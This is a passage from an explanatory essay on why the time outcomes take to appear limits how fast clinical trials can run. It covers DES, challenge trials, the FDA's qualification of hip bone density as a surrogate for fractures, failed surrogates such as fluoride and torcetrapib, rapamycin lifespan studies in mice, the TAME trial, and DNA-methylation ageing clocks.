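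DES harmed the daughters of women who took it during pregnancy. *Vaginal Adenocarcinoma* describes seven patients aged 15 to 22 whom a Boston hospital treated for a rare vaginal cancer between 1966 and 1969. Their doctor, Arthur Herbst, and his colleagues published the link to DES in 1971, and the drug left the US market that year, though some other countries used it into the 1980s. *Cancer of the vagina* places the dangerous exposure in the first 16 weeks of pregnancy and most diagnoses between the ages of 14 and 22.

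Seven patients were enough to raise the alarm because vaginal cancer is rare and mostly affects women over 50. When a disease hardly ever occurs without the exposure, the hazard ratio is very large and a few cases are enough to detect the effect. The delay came from the time the daughters took to grow up. If a trial in 1938 had given DES to 10,000 pregnant women, about 5,000 would have had daughters, and at the estimated rate of one cancer per 750 exposed daughters, about seven daughters would have developed it. A trial with a million women would have led to more than 650 cancers, but hardly any would have appeared before the early 1950s.

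Even then, the follow-up would have been incomplete. Doctors have seen cases in exposed women as old as 55, and one review of 420 cases found a small second peak at age 42. In *Risk of clear-cell adenocarcinoma of the vagina and cervix among US women*, published half a century after the drug's withdrawal, White, Weir and colleagues (2022) were still investigating whether the extra risk lasts into later life. They found higher rates among women born between 1947 and 1971 than among women born earlier. The comparison is indirect because cancer registries record when a woman was born but not whether her mother took DES.

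DES is a hormone that acted on organs as they formed, so its history is no reason to expect cancers from a vaccine. But it does show that a short trial cannot rule out harms that take years to appear. A study of COVID-19 vaccination in pregnancy that began in 2021 would have no teenagers to examine until the mid-2030s, however many women it enrolled.

### Infecting volunteers on purpose

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose participants to a disease instead of waiting for them to catch it. At the rate the placebo group caught COVID-19 in 2020, it would take about two years for one case to occur among seven unvaccinated people. UW Medicine's *Malaria vaccine shows 87% efficacy in clinical trial* (November 2026) reports a challenge trial in which all seven people in the placebo group became infected after exposure to the malaria parasite.

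The vaccine, PfSPZ-LARC2, consists of live malaria parasites genetically altered so that they cannot finish growing in the liver. According to Vetogate's *يمنع نموه داخل الكبد، لقاح جديد يقي من عدوى الملاريا بنسبة 87%* (2026), researchers waited 12 to 16 weeks after the volunteers' last dose, then exposed them to a different strain from the one in the vaccine. Two of the 15 vaccinated people became infected, which gives the efficacy of 87%. Everyone who caught malaria received prompt treatment. Twenty-two people were enough to show that the vaccine works but too few to measure its efficacy precisely, since two infections among 15 people are compatible with an efficacy anywhere from about 60% to 98%.

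The challenge does not shorten the natural wait of 12 to 16 weeks before exposure. To learn whether protection lasts two years, researchers would have to vaccinate people, wait two years and then infect them. They would get the answer soon afterwards, and from far fewer people than a field trial needs.

In March 2020, *Human Challenge Studies to Accelerate Coronavirus Vaccine Licensure* proposed human challenge studies of COVID-19 vaccines in healthy volunteers aged about 20 to 45. Before testing any vaccine, researchers would have to find a dose of virus that infected most unprotected people without making them sicker than natural infection does. In early 2020 the British government commissioned a team to build such a programme, according to *Proceedings of the inaugural symposium on dengue human challenge studies*. *Changes in memory and cognition during the SARS-CoV-2 human challenge study*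 reports that the 36 volunteers, aged 18 to 30, entered the study between 6 March and 8 July 2021. They received the virus through the nose, spent at least 14 days in quarantine and returned for checks for about a year, the last of them in July 2022.

The first volunteer therefore began four months after Pfizer had announced its result. The challenge study itself was quick, but preparing for it took about a year, and during the pandemic ordinary exposure produced cases sooner. Most of that year went on organisation and safety precautions, not on any natural wait, so a programme that had its virus, dose and isolation rooms ready before an outbreak could start much earlier. Researchers are still building such programmes. *A Canadian first* (Chin, 2026) reports that Canada's first influenza challenge study is under way in Montreal and Halifax and aims to establish a model for evaluating vaccines.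 MUSICC, an international consortium, was recruiting for its second coronavirus challenge study in August 2026.

Challenge studies show the first days of an infection particularly well, since researchers know the hour it began. In the British study, they measured the virus in the nose and throat every 12 hours. *Temporal dynamics of antigen-specific T cell expansion in primary SARS-CoV-2 infection* reports that 18 of the 34 volunteers without earlier immunity developed a sustained infection, and that none had live virus by day 28. Some of the others had brief traces of virus but no symptoms or antibodies, which *Human challenge models for vaccine development* calls an unexpected finding. Pfizer's main analysis would have missed these cases because it counted only people with symptoms.

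The researchers chose young, healthy volunteers to avoid serious illness, and none became seriously ill. But a challenge study limited to such people cannot show whether a vaccine prevents severe disease or protects the elderly. The Pfizer trial had some evidence on severe disease by March 2021, with 30 severe cases in the placebo group and one in the vaccine group. A few dozen volunteers are also too few to reveal rare side effects, and one chosen strain may not represent those in circulation. Above all, the method suits diseases that begin within days and that doctors can treat or expect to pass. Researchers testing osteoporosis drugs cannot give volunteers hip fractures, so they have had to look for something they can measure earlier.

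## Bone density in place of fractures in osteoporosis trials

Osteoporosis weakens the bones, mostly in women past the menopause, and many patients learn they have it only when a bone breaks. The Institute for Progress, a US think tank, puts the chance of dying within a year of a hip fracture at 25%. Treatment is meant to prevent fractures, so companies have won approval for new drugs since the mid-1990s by showing that women who take them break fewer bones. The final phase of testing typically involves 10,000 to 16,000 people, lasts three to five years and costs $500 million or more.

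The trials are so large because fractures are rare in any one year, even among women at high risk. *The relationship between treatment-related changes in total hip BMD* (Vilaca, Schini and colleagues, 2024) pooled 18 trials that recorded hip fractures, with median follow-up ranging from one year to more than eight. Of the 117,469 participants, 1,243 broke a hip, or about one in a hundred. Good drugs prevent 40% to 50% of hip fractures. By the event formula from the vaccine trials, showing an effect of that size takes between 88 and 161 fractures, and at one fracture per hundred participants, that requires roughly 8,000 to 15,000 people. Vertebral (spine) fractures were about five times as common in these trials, so a trial that counted only those could be much smaller.

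The success of earlier drugs has made later trials harder. Once effective treatments exist, doctors hesitate to give a placebo to a woman who is likely to break a bone. *Legacy Biomarker Qualification Project Status Update 1* (2016), a submission to the FDA from the Foundation for the National Institutes of Health (FNIH), explains that companies have therefore enrolled women at lower risk. These women have fewer fractures, so the trials need more participants. A trial of the drug odanacatib needed more than 16,000 people for five years. A company could still shorten a trial by enrolling more people, as Pfizer did with its vaccine, but finishing the odanacatib trial in one year would take 80,000 women and would miss any benefit that takes longer to build up.

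Choosing better drugs does not reduce the number of fractures a trial needs. Osteoporosis already has an unusually good animal model, the ovariectomised rat. Removing a rat's ovaries cuts off most of its oestrogen, and the rat then loses bone much as a woman does after the menopause. *Ovariectomized rat model of osteoporosis* notes that the FDA rated the rat an excellent model of the disease in its 1994 guidelines. According to *Preclinical Rodent Models for Human Bone Disease*, the model has predicted drugs' effects on bone mass and strength in women very well, provided that researchers use old enough rats and measure the right region of bone.

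Teslo, in *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* (2026), links the rat model to the high success rate of osteoporosis drugs in the final phase of testing, which is 83.7% against 57.8% across all diseases. Some of that success may have come from testing close relatives of drugs that already worked, since 10 of the 22 trials in Vilaca and colleagues' full analysis were of a single class, the bisphosphonates. *The effect of black cohosh extract and risedronate coadministration on bone health* notes that rats do not break bones spontaneously when their oestrogen falls, that their bones never stop growing, and that their dense outer bone renews itself differently from that of humans. Rat experiments can therefore show that a drug makes bone denser and stronger, but not how many fractures it will prevent in women who fall. Being 84% sure of a drug, rather than 50% sure, also does not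 reduce the number of fractures a company needs to prove that it works.

### Each trial as a single point

Bone mineral density is the amount of mineral in a given area of bone. DXA scanners measure it by passing weak X-rays of two energies through the body. Bone density predicts fractures well. In a study cited by FNIH of 9,704 American women, the quarter with the lowest hip density broke hips about ten times as often as the quarter with the highest. But this doesn't show that raising density prevents fractures. Premature heartbeats also predicted which heart patients would die, and drugs that suppressed them killed people. Researchers therefore have to compare treatments' effects on density and on fractures in trials that measured both.

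The Study to Advance Bone Mineral Density as a Regulatory Endpoint (SABRE) began in 2013. Its leaders, at Harvard, the University of California, San Francisco, and the University of Sheffield, gathered individual patients' records from more than 50 trials. Project members Vilaca and colleagues used the 22 placebo-controlled trials, with 122,235 participants in total, that recorded both hip density and fractures.

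They reduced each trial to two numbers. The first was the average percentage change in hip density in the treated group minus the change in the placebo group. If treated women gained 2% and women on placebo lost 1%, the difference was 3 percentage points. The second was the treatment's effect on fractures over the whole trial, usually expressed as a hazard ratio. They plotted the logarithm of the fracture effect against the density difference, with one point per trial, and fitted a straight line, giving more weight to trials with more precise fracture results. If density is a good surrogate, trials with larger gains in density should show larger reductions in fractures, and the points should lie close to the line.

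R-squared is the share of the variation in fracture effects between trials that the differences in density account for. It would be 1 if every trial fell on the regression line and 0 if density gave no information. There is no official threshold, but researchers often cite 0.65 as a sign of a strong surrogate. The Institute for Progress notes that diastolic blood pressure, a long-accepted surrogate for stroke, reaches only 0.58.

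| Fracture type | R-squared at 12 months | R-squared at 24 months (95% interval) | Threshold at 12 months | Threshold at 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vertebral | 0.59 | 0.73 (0.33 to 0.84) | 0.84% | 1.43% |
| Hip | 0.27 | 0.41 (0.02 to 0.65) | 1.76% | 3.07% |
| Non-vertebral | 0.27 | 0.53 (0.11 to 0.72) | 1.16% | 2.13% |
| All with symptoms | 0.46 | 0.71 (0.32 to 0.83) | 1.37% | 2.04% |

The intervals are wide because the analysis compares trials, not patients, and only 14 or 15 trials measured density at 24 months. For hip fractures, the interval runs from almost no relationship to a strong one. Hip fractures are so rare that the 14 trials in that analysis had only 837 between them, about 60 each. With so few fractures, chance also shifts each trial's estimated effect and lowers r-squared, even if density predicts the true effect well.

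In the full analysis, bone density at 24 months looks like a much better guide to fractures than density at 12 months, but much of that gap may come from the extra trials included at 12 months. *Treatment-related changes in total hip bone mineral density are applicable to trials* (Vilaca, Lui and colleagues, 2025) also includes a separate analysis of only the drugs that slow the breakdown of bone. In that analysis, the same 12 trials supplied both measurements for vertebral fractures, and r-squared rose only from 0.70 at 12 months to 0.78 at 24. Measurements at 18 months seem to do nearly as well as those at 24, with an r-squared of 0.69 for vertebral fractures and 0.39 for hip fractures, but this is weak evidence that a trial could stop at 18 months. Ten of the trials did not scan anyone at 18 months, so the team used the average of their 12-month and 24-month results instead.

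A company also needs to know the surrogate threshold effect, which is the smallest difference in density between treated and untreated groups that would predict a significant reduction in fractures. To find it, the team drew a band around the fitted line that should contain 95% of future trials, then found where the band's upper edge crosses a hazard ratio of 1 (no effect). At 24 months, the threshold is 1.43% for vertebral fractures and 3.07% for hip fractures. A drug that raises hip density by 3.5% more than placebo should therefore prevent at least some hip fractures. A 2% gain over placebo may also prevent some, but the density result would not be enough to show it.

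A gain in bone density above the threshold predicts some benefit, which may be small. A predicted 30% cut in vertebral fractures requires a gain of 3.0%, about twice the threshold. The threshold is also uncertain, with a 95% interval of 0.31% to 2.46% for vertebral fractures. In its submission to the FDA, the team suggested requiring a gain of 4% to 5%, at which it thought a reduction in hip and non-vertebral fractures would be almost certain.

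The relationship seems to hold for drugs that work in different ways, though there is less evidence for some of them. Most of the trials tested drugs that slow the breakdown of bone, while future drugs are more likely to build new bone. Romosozumab does both, and raised hip density by 6% more than placebo in one year, far more than any other drug in the analysis. Its trial still fell within the band, and leaving it out slightly improved the fit at 12 months. Three trials of drugs that build bone by imitating parathyroid hormone showed larger reductions in vertebral fractures than the line predicted, but the trials were small and short.

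### What the FDA accepted

On 19 December 2025, the FDA (2025) qualified hip density as a surrogate endpoint, so it can replace fractures as the measure of whether a drug works in certain trials. These are phase 3 trials, the last and largest stage before approval, of new treatments for postmenopausal women with osteoporosis who are at risk of fracture. The endpoint is the percentage change in total hip density, measured by DXA, from the start of treatment to 24 months. Any company can use it in these trials without making the case for it again.

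The decision does not cover men, earlier scans or spine scans, where hardened arteries and worn joints can distort the reading. Kawaguchi (2026), in *Rethinking bone quality after FDA qualification of total hip BMD*, adds that the evidence compares whole trials, so it does not show that a woman whose density rises will avoid a fracture. He also expects that a drug with a new mechanism may need further evidence if it prevents fractures in ways that hip density does not reflect.

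The number of people such a trial needs depends on how precisely it must measure density. In *Monte Carlo Resampling Validates Use of Bone Mineral Density Change as Surrogate*, Dufault, Thompson and colleagues (2026) drew patients' density results at random from completed trials to make simulated trials of 100 to 1,000 people. They repeated this 1,000 times for each original trial and checked whether comparing density with the threshold led to the same conclusion as the original fracture results. Agreement generally levelled off at about 500 people, 250 in each group. Above that size, at least 90% of the simulated trials agreed with the fracture results for all three original trials with hip fractures and for nine of the 11 with vertebral fractures. Under a stricter rule, which required the lower end of the confidence interval to exceed the threshold, the number of vertebral-fracture trials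 reaching 90% agreement fell from nine to seven.

The simulations show how many people it takes to measure density well enough. They are based on the same collection of trials as the thresholds, so they do not independently test whether density predicts fractures.

A trial with 500 participants instead of 10,000 to 16,000 is 20 to 32 times smaller, but the saving in time is much less because the accepted measure still takes 24 months. A five-year trial would become two and a half times as fast and a three-year trial one and a half times as fast, while a two-year trial, the shortest in the FDA's range of two to five years, would save no time. Recruiting 500 women should also be quicker than recruiting 16,000, but that saves organisational time and doesn't shorten the natural wait. In the American Society for Bone and Mineral Research's announcement, *FDA Qualifies First Surrogate Endpoint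 for Use in Osteoporosis Clinical Trials* (2025), Mary Bouxsein, one of SABRE's leaders, says she expects trials to need fewer patients, which would make them "more affordable and perhaps quicker". The Institute for Progress estimated that density trials would take less than 18 months, but the measure that the FDA qualified takes 24.

Adding participants cannot shorten the 24 months, because each woman's bones need time to respond. Density often rises less in the second year than in the first, so a scan at 12 months would often capture more than half of the effect. A regulator could accept that scan, as it could accept an earlier test of concrete, but the prediction would be less certain. The SABRE team preferred 24 months partly because it thought the longer period would better reflect the effects of bone-building drugs. A two-year trial does not suit some drugs. Doctors give romosozumab,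 for example, for only 12 months, so a 24-month result would also include the effect of whatever treatment came next.

### Better markers and worse outcomes

Companies had relied on bone density before, and sodium fluoride was the main reason they stopped. In a four-year trial, 202 women with osteoporosis and earlier vertebral fractures took 75 milligrams of fluoride a day or a placebo. Compared with placebo, fluoride raised density by 35% in the lower spine and 12% in the neck of the thigh bone, at the hip. But the fluoride group had 163 new vertebral fractures against 136 in the placebo group, a difference that could be due to chance. It also had 72 fractures elsewhere, against 24 in the placebo group. The Institute for Progress explains that fluoride enters the mineral crystals of bone and makes them denser but more brittle.

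A two-year trial of fluoride might not have revealed that it raises the risk of non-vertebral fractures. Cochrane's *Fluoride can increase bone mineral density at the lumbar spine*, a review of 11 trials with 1,429 people, found no clear increase in these fractures at two years (relative risk 1.2, 95% confidence interval 0.68 to 2.1) but a clear increase at four years (relative risk 1.85, 95% confidence interval 1.36 to 2.5). Bone density in the lower spine rose steadily throughout.

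Fluoride's 12% gain at the neck of the thigh bone is about four times SABRE's threshold for hip fractures, although that threshold is for the whole hip. None of the 22 trials behind SABRE's fitted line tested fluoride. The line therefore describes drugs that act mainly through the cells that build and break down bone, and a drug that changes the mineral itself could fall far from it. The Institute for Progress considers fluoride an exception that would no longer reach patients, because companies must now show in animals that density and bone strength rise together. This requirement is a reasonable safeguard against drugs that weaken bone in ways animal experiments can detect, but it does not protect against harm to other organs.

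In 1989, the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test for surrogates, known as the Prentice criterion. The surrogate must capture a treatment's entire effect on the clinical endpoint, so people with the same surrogate value must have the same risk whether or not they took the drug. Bone density fails this test for fluoride, because a woman who reaches a given density by taking fluoride has weaker bones than a woman who has that density naturally.

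One way to express the criterion is to split a drug's effect into two parts:

ln HR = βΔ + γ

Here HR is the hazard ratio for the clinical endpoint, Δ is the drug's effect on the marker, β is the change in ln HR for each unit of change in the marker, and γ is the drug's effect on ln HR by other routes. The Prentice criterion requires γ to be zero. If γ is positive and larger than the benefit from βΔ, the drug harms the patient even though it improves the marker. Studies of untreated people can help estimate β but not γ, because nobody in them took the drug.

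The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST), which tested the drugs against premature heartbeats, is a particularly clear example because it admitted only patients in whom the drugs had already improved the marker. Before the main trial, doctors tried up to three drugs on each patient, and the drugs suppressed the extra beats in 75% of the first 2,309 people recruited. Researchers then randomly assigned these responders to continue the drug that had worked or to take a placebo.

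Investigators in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial stopped two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, in 1989 because too many patients were dying. In the final count reported by NEJM Journal Watch (1991), 63 of 755 patients on these drugs (8.3%) had died after an average of ten months, against 26 of 743 (3.5%) on placebo. According to *Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial*, arrhythmia killed 43 patients on the drugs and 16 on placebo. The drugs had probably set off fatal rhythms in some patients while suppressing the milder disturbances that doctors were counting. A trial that counted deaths gave a clear answer within a year, so the surrogate was not needed to avoid a long wait.

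Torcetrapib, a Pfizer drug, raised HDL, the "good" cholesterol, by blocking a protein called CETP. People with more HDL have less heart disease, so Pfizer expected the drug to prevent heart attacks. Its trial, ILLUMINATE, randomly assigned 15,067 people at high risk to take torcetrapib with atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, or atorvastatin alone. Pfizer stopped the trial in December 2006, when 82 people on torcetrapib had died, compared with 51 in the other group, according to Medical Xpress' *Major paper informs debate on use of good cholesterol raising drugs* (2007). A month earlier, the board monitoring patient safety had seen no reason to stop. The final analysis found a 58% higher risk of death on torcetrapib (95% interval 14% to 119%) and a 25% higher risk of a cardiovascular event.

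Nobody has established why the patients died. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure, but the American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients with larger rises were less likely to die than those with smaller ones. The drug also raised aldosterone, a hormone that affects the body's balance of salts. The investigators considered this as a cause, and could not rule out harm from blocking CETP itself. Lincoff, Nicholls and colleagues' *Evacetrapib and Cardiovascular Outcomes in High-Risk Vascular Disease* reports on a later drug of the same class. Evacetrapib also improved patients' cholesterol, yet 12.9% of them had a cardiovascular event over a median of 26 months, against 12.8% on placebo. This suggests that the changes in cholesterol brought little benefit, and that torcetrapib's extra harm came at least partly from something specific to that drug.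 In the formula's terms, βΔ was close to zero for both drugs and γ was positive for torcetrapib.

Bone density does not fully meet the Prentice criterion either. In FNIH's submission, adding each patient's change in hip density to the statistical model removed an estimated 62% of the treatments' effect on vertebral fractures, 65% of the effect on hip fractures (95% interval 31% to 98%) and 67% of the effect on other non-vertebral fractures. If a drug halved the risk of hip fracture, 65% of that effect on the logarithmic scale would be a 36% reduction, and the measured change in density would not account for the rest. Some of the remainder may reflect errors in measuring density, and some may come from changes in the bone that a scan does not show.

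These other routes matter less for osteoporosis drugs than they did in CAST, because in the SABRE trials they generally helped the patient. The SABRE analysis also uses a less demanding criterion than Prentice's. Drugs with larger effects on density must reliably have had larger effects on fractures, but density need not explain the whole benefit. That relationship is enough to predict the benefit of a new drug that resembles the old ones, but not its side effects.

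Smaller trials make those side effects harder to find. Odanacatib prevented fractures, but Merck abandoned it after an analysis of its 16,000-person trial showed a higher risk of stroke. In ILLUMINATE, torcetrapib caused about four extra deaths for every 1,000 people who took it. If a trial gave such a drug to 250 people, there would be about one extra death, too few to distinguish from chance. Harm on the scale of CAST would be easier to detect, with about 21 deaths on the drug against 9 on placebo. FNIH acknowledges the problem and suggests larger and longer safety studies, perhaps after a drug is on sale. Patients could then get an effective drug sooner, but some of the time needed to learn about its harms would come after approval.

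### Twelve years to validate an old measurement

SABRE took from 2013 to 2025 to win qualification, even though doctors had used density scans since the 1980s and the project needed no new patients. According to the Institute for Progress, the team spent most of the early years finding and obtaining records. Trial data were scattered among companies, some of the data had changed owners through mergers and licensing deals, and each transfer needed its own legal agreement. The team had about $2 million for the whole project, and its leaders worked on it alongside teaching, research and patient care. One of them, Dennis Black, said more staff would have sped up data collection.

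The FDA's review took up much of the remaining time. FNIH dates the team's original letter of intent to 2016, while the Institute for Progress dates the first submission under the current programme to 2018. The agency accepted the full plan for the analysis in 2022. In March 2024, ASBMR (2024) announced that the FDA had promised a ruling within ten months, but the ruling took almost 21. Meanwhile, in July 2025, the agency allowed one company, Entera Bio, to use bone density as the endpoint of its phase 3 trial.

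Almost all of the 12 years was therefore institutional delay. A small part may have been natural, because companies could not share interim results from ongoing trials, and the team received the odanacatib data only in 2018. Most of the natural wait came before SABRE began, when researchers spent years following women in each of the trials that the project later pooled. They published the main results between 1995 and 2019. Because those researchers had already waited for the fractures to occur, the team could have done its analysis in months with unlimited staff and immediate decisions.

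A new marker would not have this advantage unless past trials had recorded it or kept samples in which researchers could still measure it. Otherwise, researchers would have to run new trials that measured both the marker and the clinical endpoint. If a dozen or more suitable drugs were ready, these trials could run at the same time, and the unavoidable wait for fractures would be about the length of one trial, three to five years. In practice, drugs arrive one at a time, and the Institute for Progress expects that validating newly discovered markers could take several decades under the current system. The wait is even longer when the outcome takes most of a lifetime to appear, as it does for the ageing clocks that researchers hope to use in trials of anti-ageing drugs.

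## Lifespans and ageing clocks in tests of ageing drugs

The most direct way to test a drug against ageing is to give it to some animals, withhold it from others and record when each one dies. The US National Institute on Aging has run such tests in mice since 2003 through its Interventions Testing Program. The Jackson Laboratory in Maine, the University of Michigan and the University of Texas Health Science Center in San Antonio test each compound in parallel. They breed their mice from four inbred strains, so each animal is genetically unique. Mice of a single strain tend to die of the same few diseases, so a drug that only delayed one of those diseases could appear to slow ageing.

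According to The Jackson Laboratory, each site gives a compound to 44 males and 36 females, usually from the age of four months, and keeps twice as many untreated mice for comparison. Across the three sites, that makes 240 treated and 480 untreated mice. Breeding them takes six to eight months.

The programme's best-known result concerns rapamycin, a drug that doctors use to suppress the immune system in transplant patients. It blocks mTOR, a protein that helps cells match their growth to the available nutrients. In *Rapamycin fed late in life extends lifespan in genetically heterogeneous mice* (2009), Harrison, Strong and colleagues started the treatment when the mice were 600 days old. As a share of maximum lifespan, that is roughly equivalent to age 60 in a person.

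| | Females | Males |
|---|---|---|
| Age by which 90% of untreated mice had died | 1,094 days | 1,078 days |
| Age by which 90% of treated mice had died | 1,245 days | 1,179 days |
| Gain in mean lifespan | 13% | 9% |
| Gain in life expectancy from day 600 | 38% | 28% |

Rapamycin lengthened the lives of both male and female mice at all three sites, though the gain in males' mean lifespan ranged from 5% to 15%. At two sites the treated and untreated mice had eaten slightly different food before day 600, which might explain part of the difference in males. The Jackson Laboratory fed both groups the same food and still found a benefit. *Bench to bedside* reports that at least twelve other groups have since studied rapamycin's effect on mouse lifespan, and calls the drug the most reproducible of its kind. Its success is unusual, as two other compounds the programme tested alongside it had no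 effect, and The Jackson Laboratory says just over 15 life-extending compounds have been found since 2003.

*Effect of rapamycin on aging and age-related diseases* dates the start of the study to 2006, so the answer took about three years. Using more mice would have made the estimate more precise without making the mice die sooner. A laboratory that already keeps old mice can save time by starting treatment late. Nine in ten treated females had died 645 days after treatment began, whereas following females from birth to the same point takes 1,245 days. Analysing the data early can save some more months. In a second group of mice, which received rapamycin from day 270, Harrison and colleagues could see lower mortality when 51% of the females and 68% of the males had died, but they could not yet tell how much the drug extended the longest lives.

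### Whether results carry over from short-lived animals

Researchers use mice as a stand-in for people, and some use animals that age faster still. *Translatability of life‐extending pharmacological treatments between different species* describes an experiment in which the longest-lived *C. elegans* worm on rapamycin survived for 31 days, 29% longer than untreated worms. About forty such experiments could be run one after another in the time that the treated female mice took to die. African turquoise killifish, which hatch in seasonal pools, live for four to six months and have the advantage of being vertebrates. Mice live for about two and a half years, dogs for roughly 8 to 15, depending mostly on their size, and people in rich countries for about 80.

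Rapamycin extends life in yeast, worms, flies and mice, so very different organisms seem to share at least one mechanism of ageing. But the size of the effect varies even within one species. Another worm experiment, with a different strain, found a gain of only 9%. The rapamycin results also don't show how often drugs that extend life in worms do so in mice, because the programme chose to test rapamycin partly on the basis of earlier results in worms and yeast.

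Nobody can calculate how often lifespan tests in mice, fish or worms correctly predict a drug's effect in people, because no drug has yet been shown to extend human lifespan by slowing ageing. By contrast, rats without ovaries became an accepted model of osteoporosis because companies went on to test the same drugs in thousands of women.

Dogs may be a better guide, since they live in people's homes, receive medical care and develop cancer and heart disease naturally. The Test of Rapamycin in Aging Dogs, part of the Dog Aging Project, was designed for 580 healthy dogs aged seven or more. They receive rapamycin or a placebo for one year, and researchers follow them for two more. The company Loyal is testing another drug, LOY-002, in about 1,300 older dogs. Both trials save time by starting late in the dogs' lives, as Harrison and colleagues did. A clear result from either would come from animals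 that share much of their owners' environment, but it would not establish that the drug works in people.

### How long a human trial would take

The best-developed plan for a human trial is Targeting Aging with Metformin (TAME). Doctors have used metformin to treat diabetes for more than 60 years, and it is cheap and safe. *The TAME Trial*, from the American Federation for Aging Research, describes a six-year study of over 3,000 people aged 65 to 79 at 14 institutions. The study would test whether metformin delays the onset or progression of age-related diseases such as heart disease, cancer and dementia.

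The trial has not begun. Leslie (2026), in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging*, reports that the trial's planners proposed it ten years ago and never raised the money. AFAR is still looking for donors. If the trial had started when proposed, it could have finished several years ago, so the delay so far is not due to how slowly people age.

Counting diseases as well as deaths makes the trial more sensitive. Suppose participants die at a rate of 2% a year at the start, and this rate doubles every eight years, which is about how fast it rises with age in adults. About 440 of 3,000 participants would then die within six years. By the event formula from the vaccine trials, 440 deaths are enough to detect a drug that cuts the death rate by 27%, at 90% power. If 5% a year developed a first major disease, there would be nearly 800 events, and the trial could detect a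 cut of about a fifth.

Whether six years is enough depends on how the drug works. If rapamycin helped 60-year-olds as much as it helped 600-day-old mice, it would add six to nine years of life, equivalent to roughly halving the death rate. A trial would need to record about 88 deaths to show that effect, and one the size of TAME would do so in about two years if the benefit began at once.

A drug that only slowed further ageing would be much harder to test, because its benefit would start at zero and build up. If it slowed ageing by 10%, a person who had taken it for t years would have the death rate of someone 0.1t years younger, and the hazard ratio would be given by

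ln HR = −0.1t × (ln 2)/8

After six years, the death rate would be only 5% lower. Averaging this growing effect over all the deaths in a trial, and putting the average into the event formula, gives roughly these requirements:

| Length of trial | Deaths needed | Participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 6 years | 55,000 | 380,000 |
| 10 years | 19,000 | 69,000 |
| 20 years | 4,500 | 6,900 |

Adding participants can shorten such a trial, but saving even a little time takes many more of them. TAME could not detect a drug that slows ageing by 10%. The smallest effect it could detect is a cut in risk of about a fifth, which is equivalent to making people about two and a half years younger, and slowing ageing by 10% would take 25 years to do that. If TAME succeeded, it would probably be because metformin acts on disease fairly quickly. That would be good for patients, but it would not show how much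 metformin slows ageing itself.

### How researchers build an ageing clock

An ageing clock is a biomarker that researchers hope to measure in place of diseases and deaths. Amodei, too, has said that reliable biomarkers of ageing would let trials run quickly. The most widely studied clocks use DNA methylation, because some sites on the DNA gain methyl tags with age and others lose them.

To build a clock, researchers take blood from many people and use a chip to measure methylation at hundreds of thousands of sites. Each measurement is the fraction of DNA copies that carry the tag at that site, from 0 to 1. A regression then looks for weights that turn these fractions into an estimate of some outcome:

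estimate = w₀ + w₁m₁ + w₂m₂ + … + wₙmₙ

Here m₁ is the methylation at the first site and w₁ is its weight. Because there are far more sites than people, an ordinary regression would fit the noise perfectly and fail on new blood samples. Researchers therefore add a penalty for large weights, which pushes most weights to zero and leaves a few dozen to about a thousand sites. The clocks differ mainly in the outcome researchers fitted them to. The table draws on *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* (Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues, 2026) and *Effect of long-term caloric restriction on DNA methylation measures of biological aging* (Waziry, Ryan and colleagues, 2023).

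| Clock | What its makers fitted it to | Training data | Sites used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannum | Calendar age | Blood | 71 |
| Horvath | Calendar age | 51 tissues and cell types | 353 |
| PhenoAge | Risk of death, through nine measures of blood chemistry | Includes 9,926 adults with 23 years of mortality follow-up | 513 |
| GrimAge | Risk of death, through estimates of blood proteins and past smoking | 2,356 adults in the Framingham study | 1,030 |
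| DunedinPACE | Pace of decline in 19 measures of blood chemistry and organ function | 817 people examined at ages 26, 32, 38 and 45 | 173 |

A clock fitted to calendar age estimates how long ago a person was born. Researchers using one in a trial look at the gap between the estimate and the person's actual age, on the theory that someone whose blood gives too high an estimate has aged faster. A perfect clock of this kind would give everyone's calendar age exactly, whatever their health, so no drug could change its reading.

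PhenoAge and GrimAge give the age at which a person's predicted risk of death would be typical. A 50-year-old with the predicted risk of an average 55-year-old gets a reading of 55. DunedinPACE estimates how many years a person ages per calendar year, so 1 is normal and 0.9 is 10% slower. A laboratory can take any of these readings from a single blood sample because other researchers spent about two decades following the people in the training data.

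The readings are also noisy. Borrus and colleagues report that retesting the same person can shift the original clocks' readings by 0.9 to 2.4 years, as much as a participant ages during a typical trial. Newer versions spread the weight over 78,464 sites, combined into broad patterns called principal components, and cut the usual shift to 0.3 to 0.8 years. These versions have the prefix PC, as in PCGrimAge.

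### What two years of eating less did to the clocks

Eating less extends life in many animals, so it is a natural test for a human ageing clock. The CALERIE trial randomly assigned 145 healthy adults who were not obese to cut their calories by 25% for two years, and 75 others to eat as usual. The 220 participants had an average age of 38. The diet group cut their calories by about 12% on average and still lost a good deal of weight.

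Waziry and colleagues later measured methylation in stored blood from 197 of the participants. The dieters' DunedinPACE fell by 2% to 3% relative to the comparison group within a year and stayed lower at two years. It fell more in people who had cut their intake by more than 10%. PhenoAge and GrimAge rose at the same rate in both groups. Waziry (2022) had reported in *Does Caloric Restriction Slow the Process of Biological Aging?* that some other clocks moved slightly in the wrong direction, though by no more than chance could explain.

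The clocks can give different results even if DunedinPACE is right. Ageing 2% to 3% more slowly for two years makes a person two to three weeks younger. PhenoAge and GrimAge estimate the risk that a person has accumulated over a lifetime, and a difference of three weeks is far too small for them to detect in a trial of this size. Waziry and colleagues make a similar point about what the clocks measure, and suggest that a measure of the speed of ageing may be more sensitive to a short intervention.

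The fall in the clock's reading might also reflect something other than slower ageing. Its makers fitted it to a set of measures, several of which improve whenever people lose weight. *Epigenome-wide Association Study Analysis of Calorie Restriction in Humans* examined groups of sites that earlier research had linked to particular traits. In the dieters, the sites linked to body weight and smoking changed in the healthy direction, while those linked to calendar age changed in the direction of older age. One would expect this pattern if the diet had made people leaner and healthier without reversing any general process of ageing.

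The trial's other measurements raise the same doubt. *Quantification of the pace of biological aging in humans* describes an age estimate based on ordinary clinical tests, which rose by 0.11 years per calendar year in the dieters and by 0.71 in the comparison group. Taken literally, these figures mean that the diet had almost stopped ageing, whereas DunedinPACE put the slowing at 2% to 3%. The two measures therefore cannot both be estimates of the same speed.

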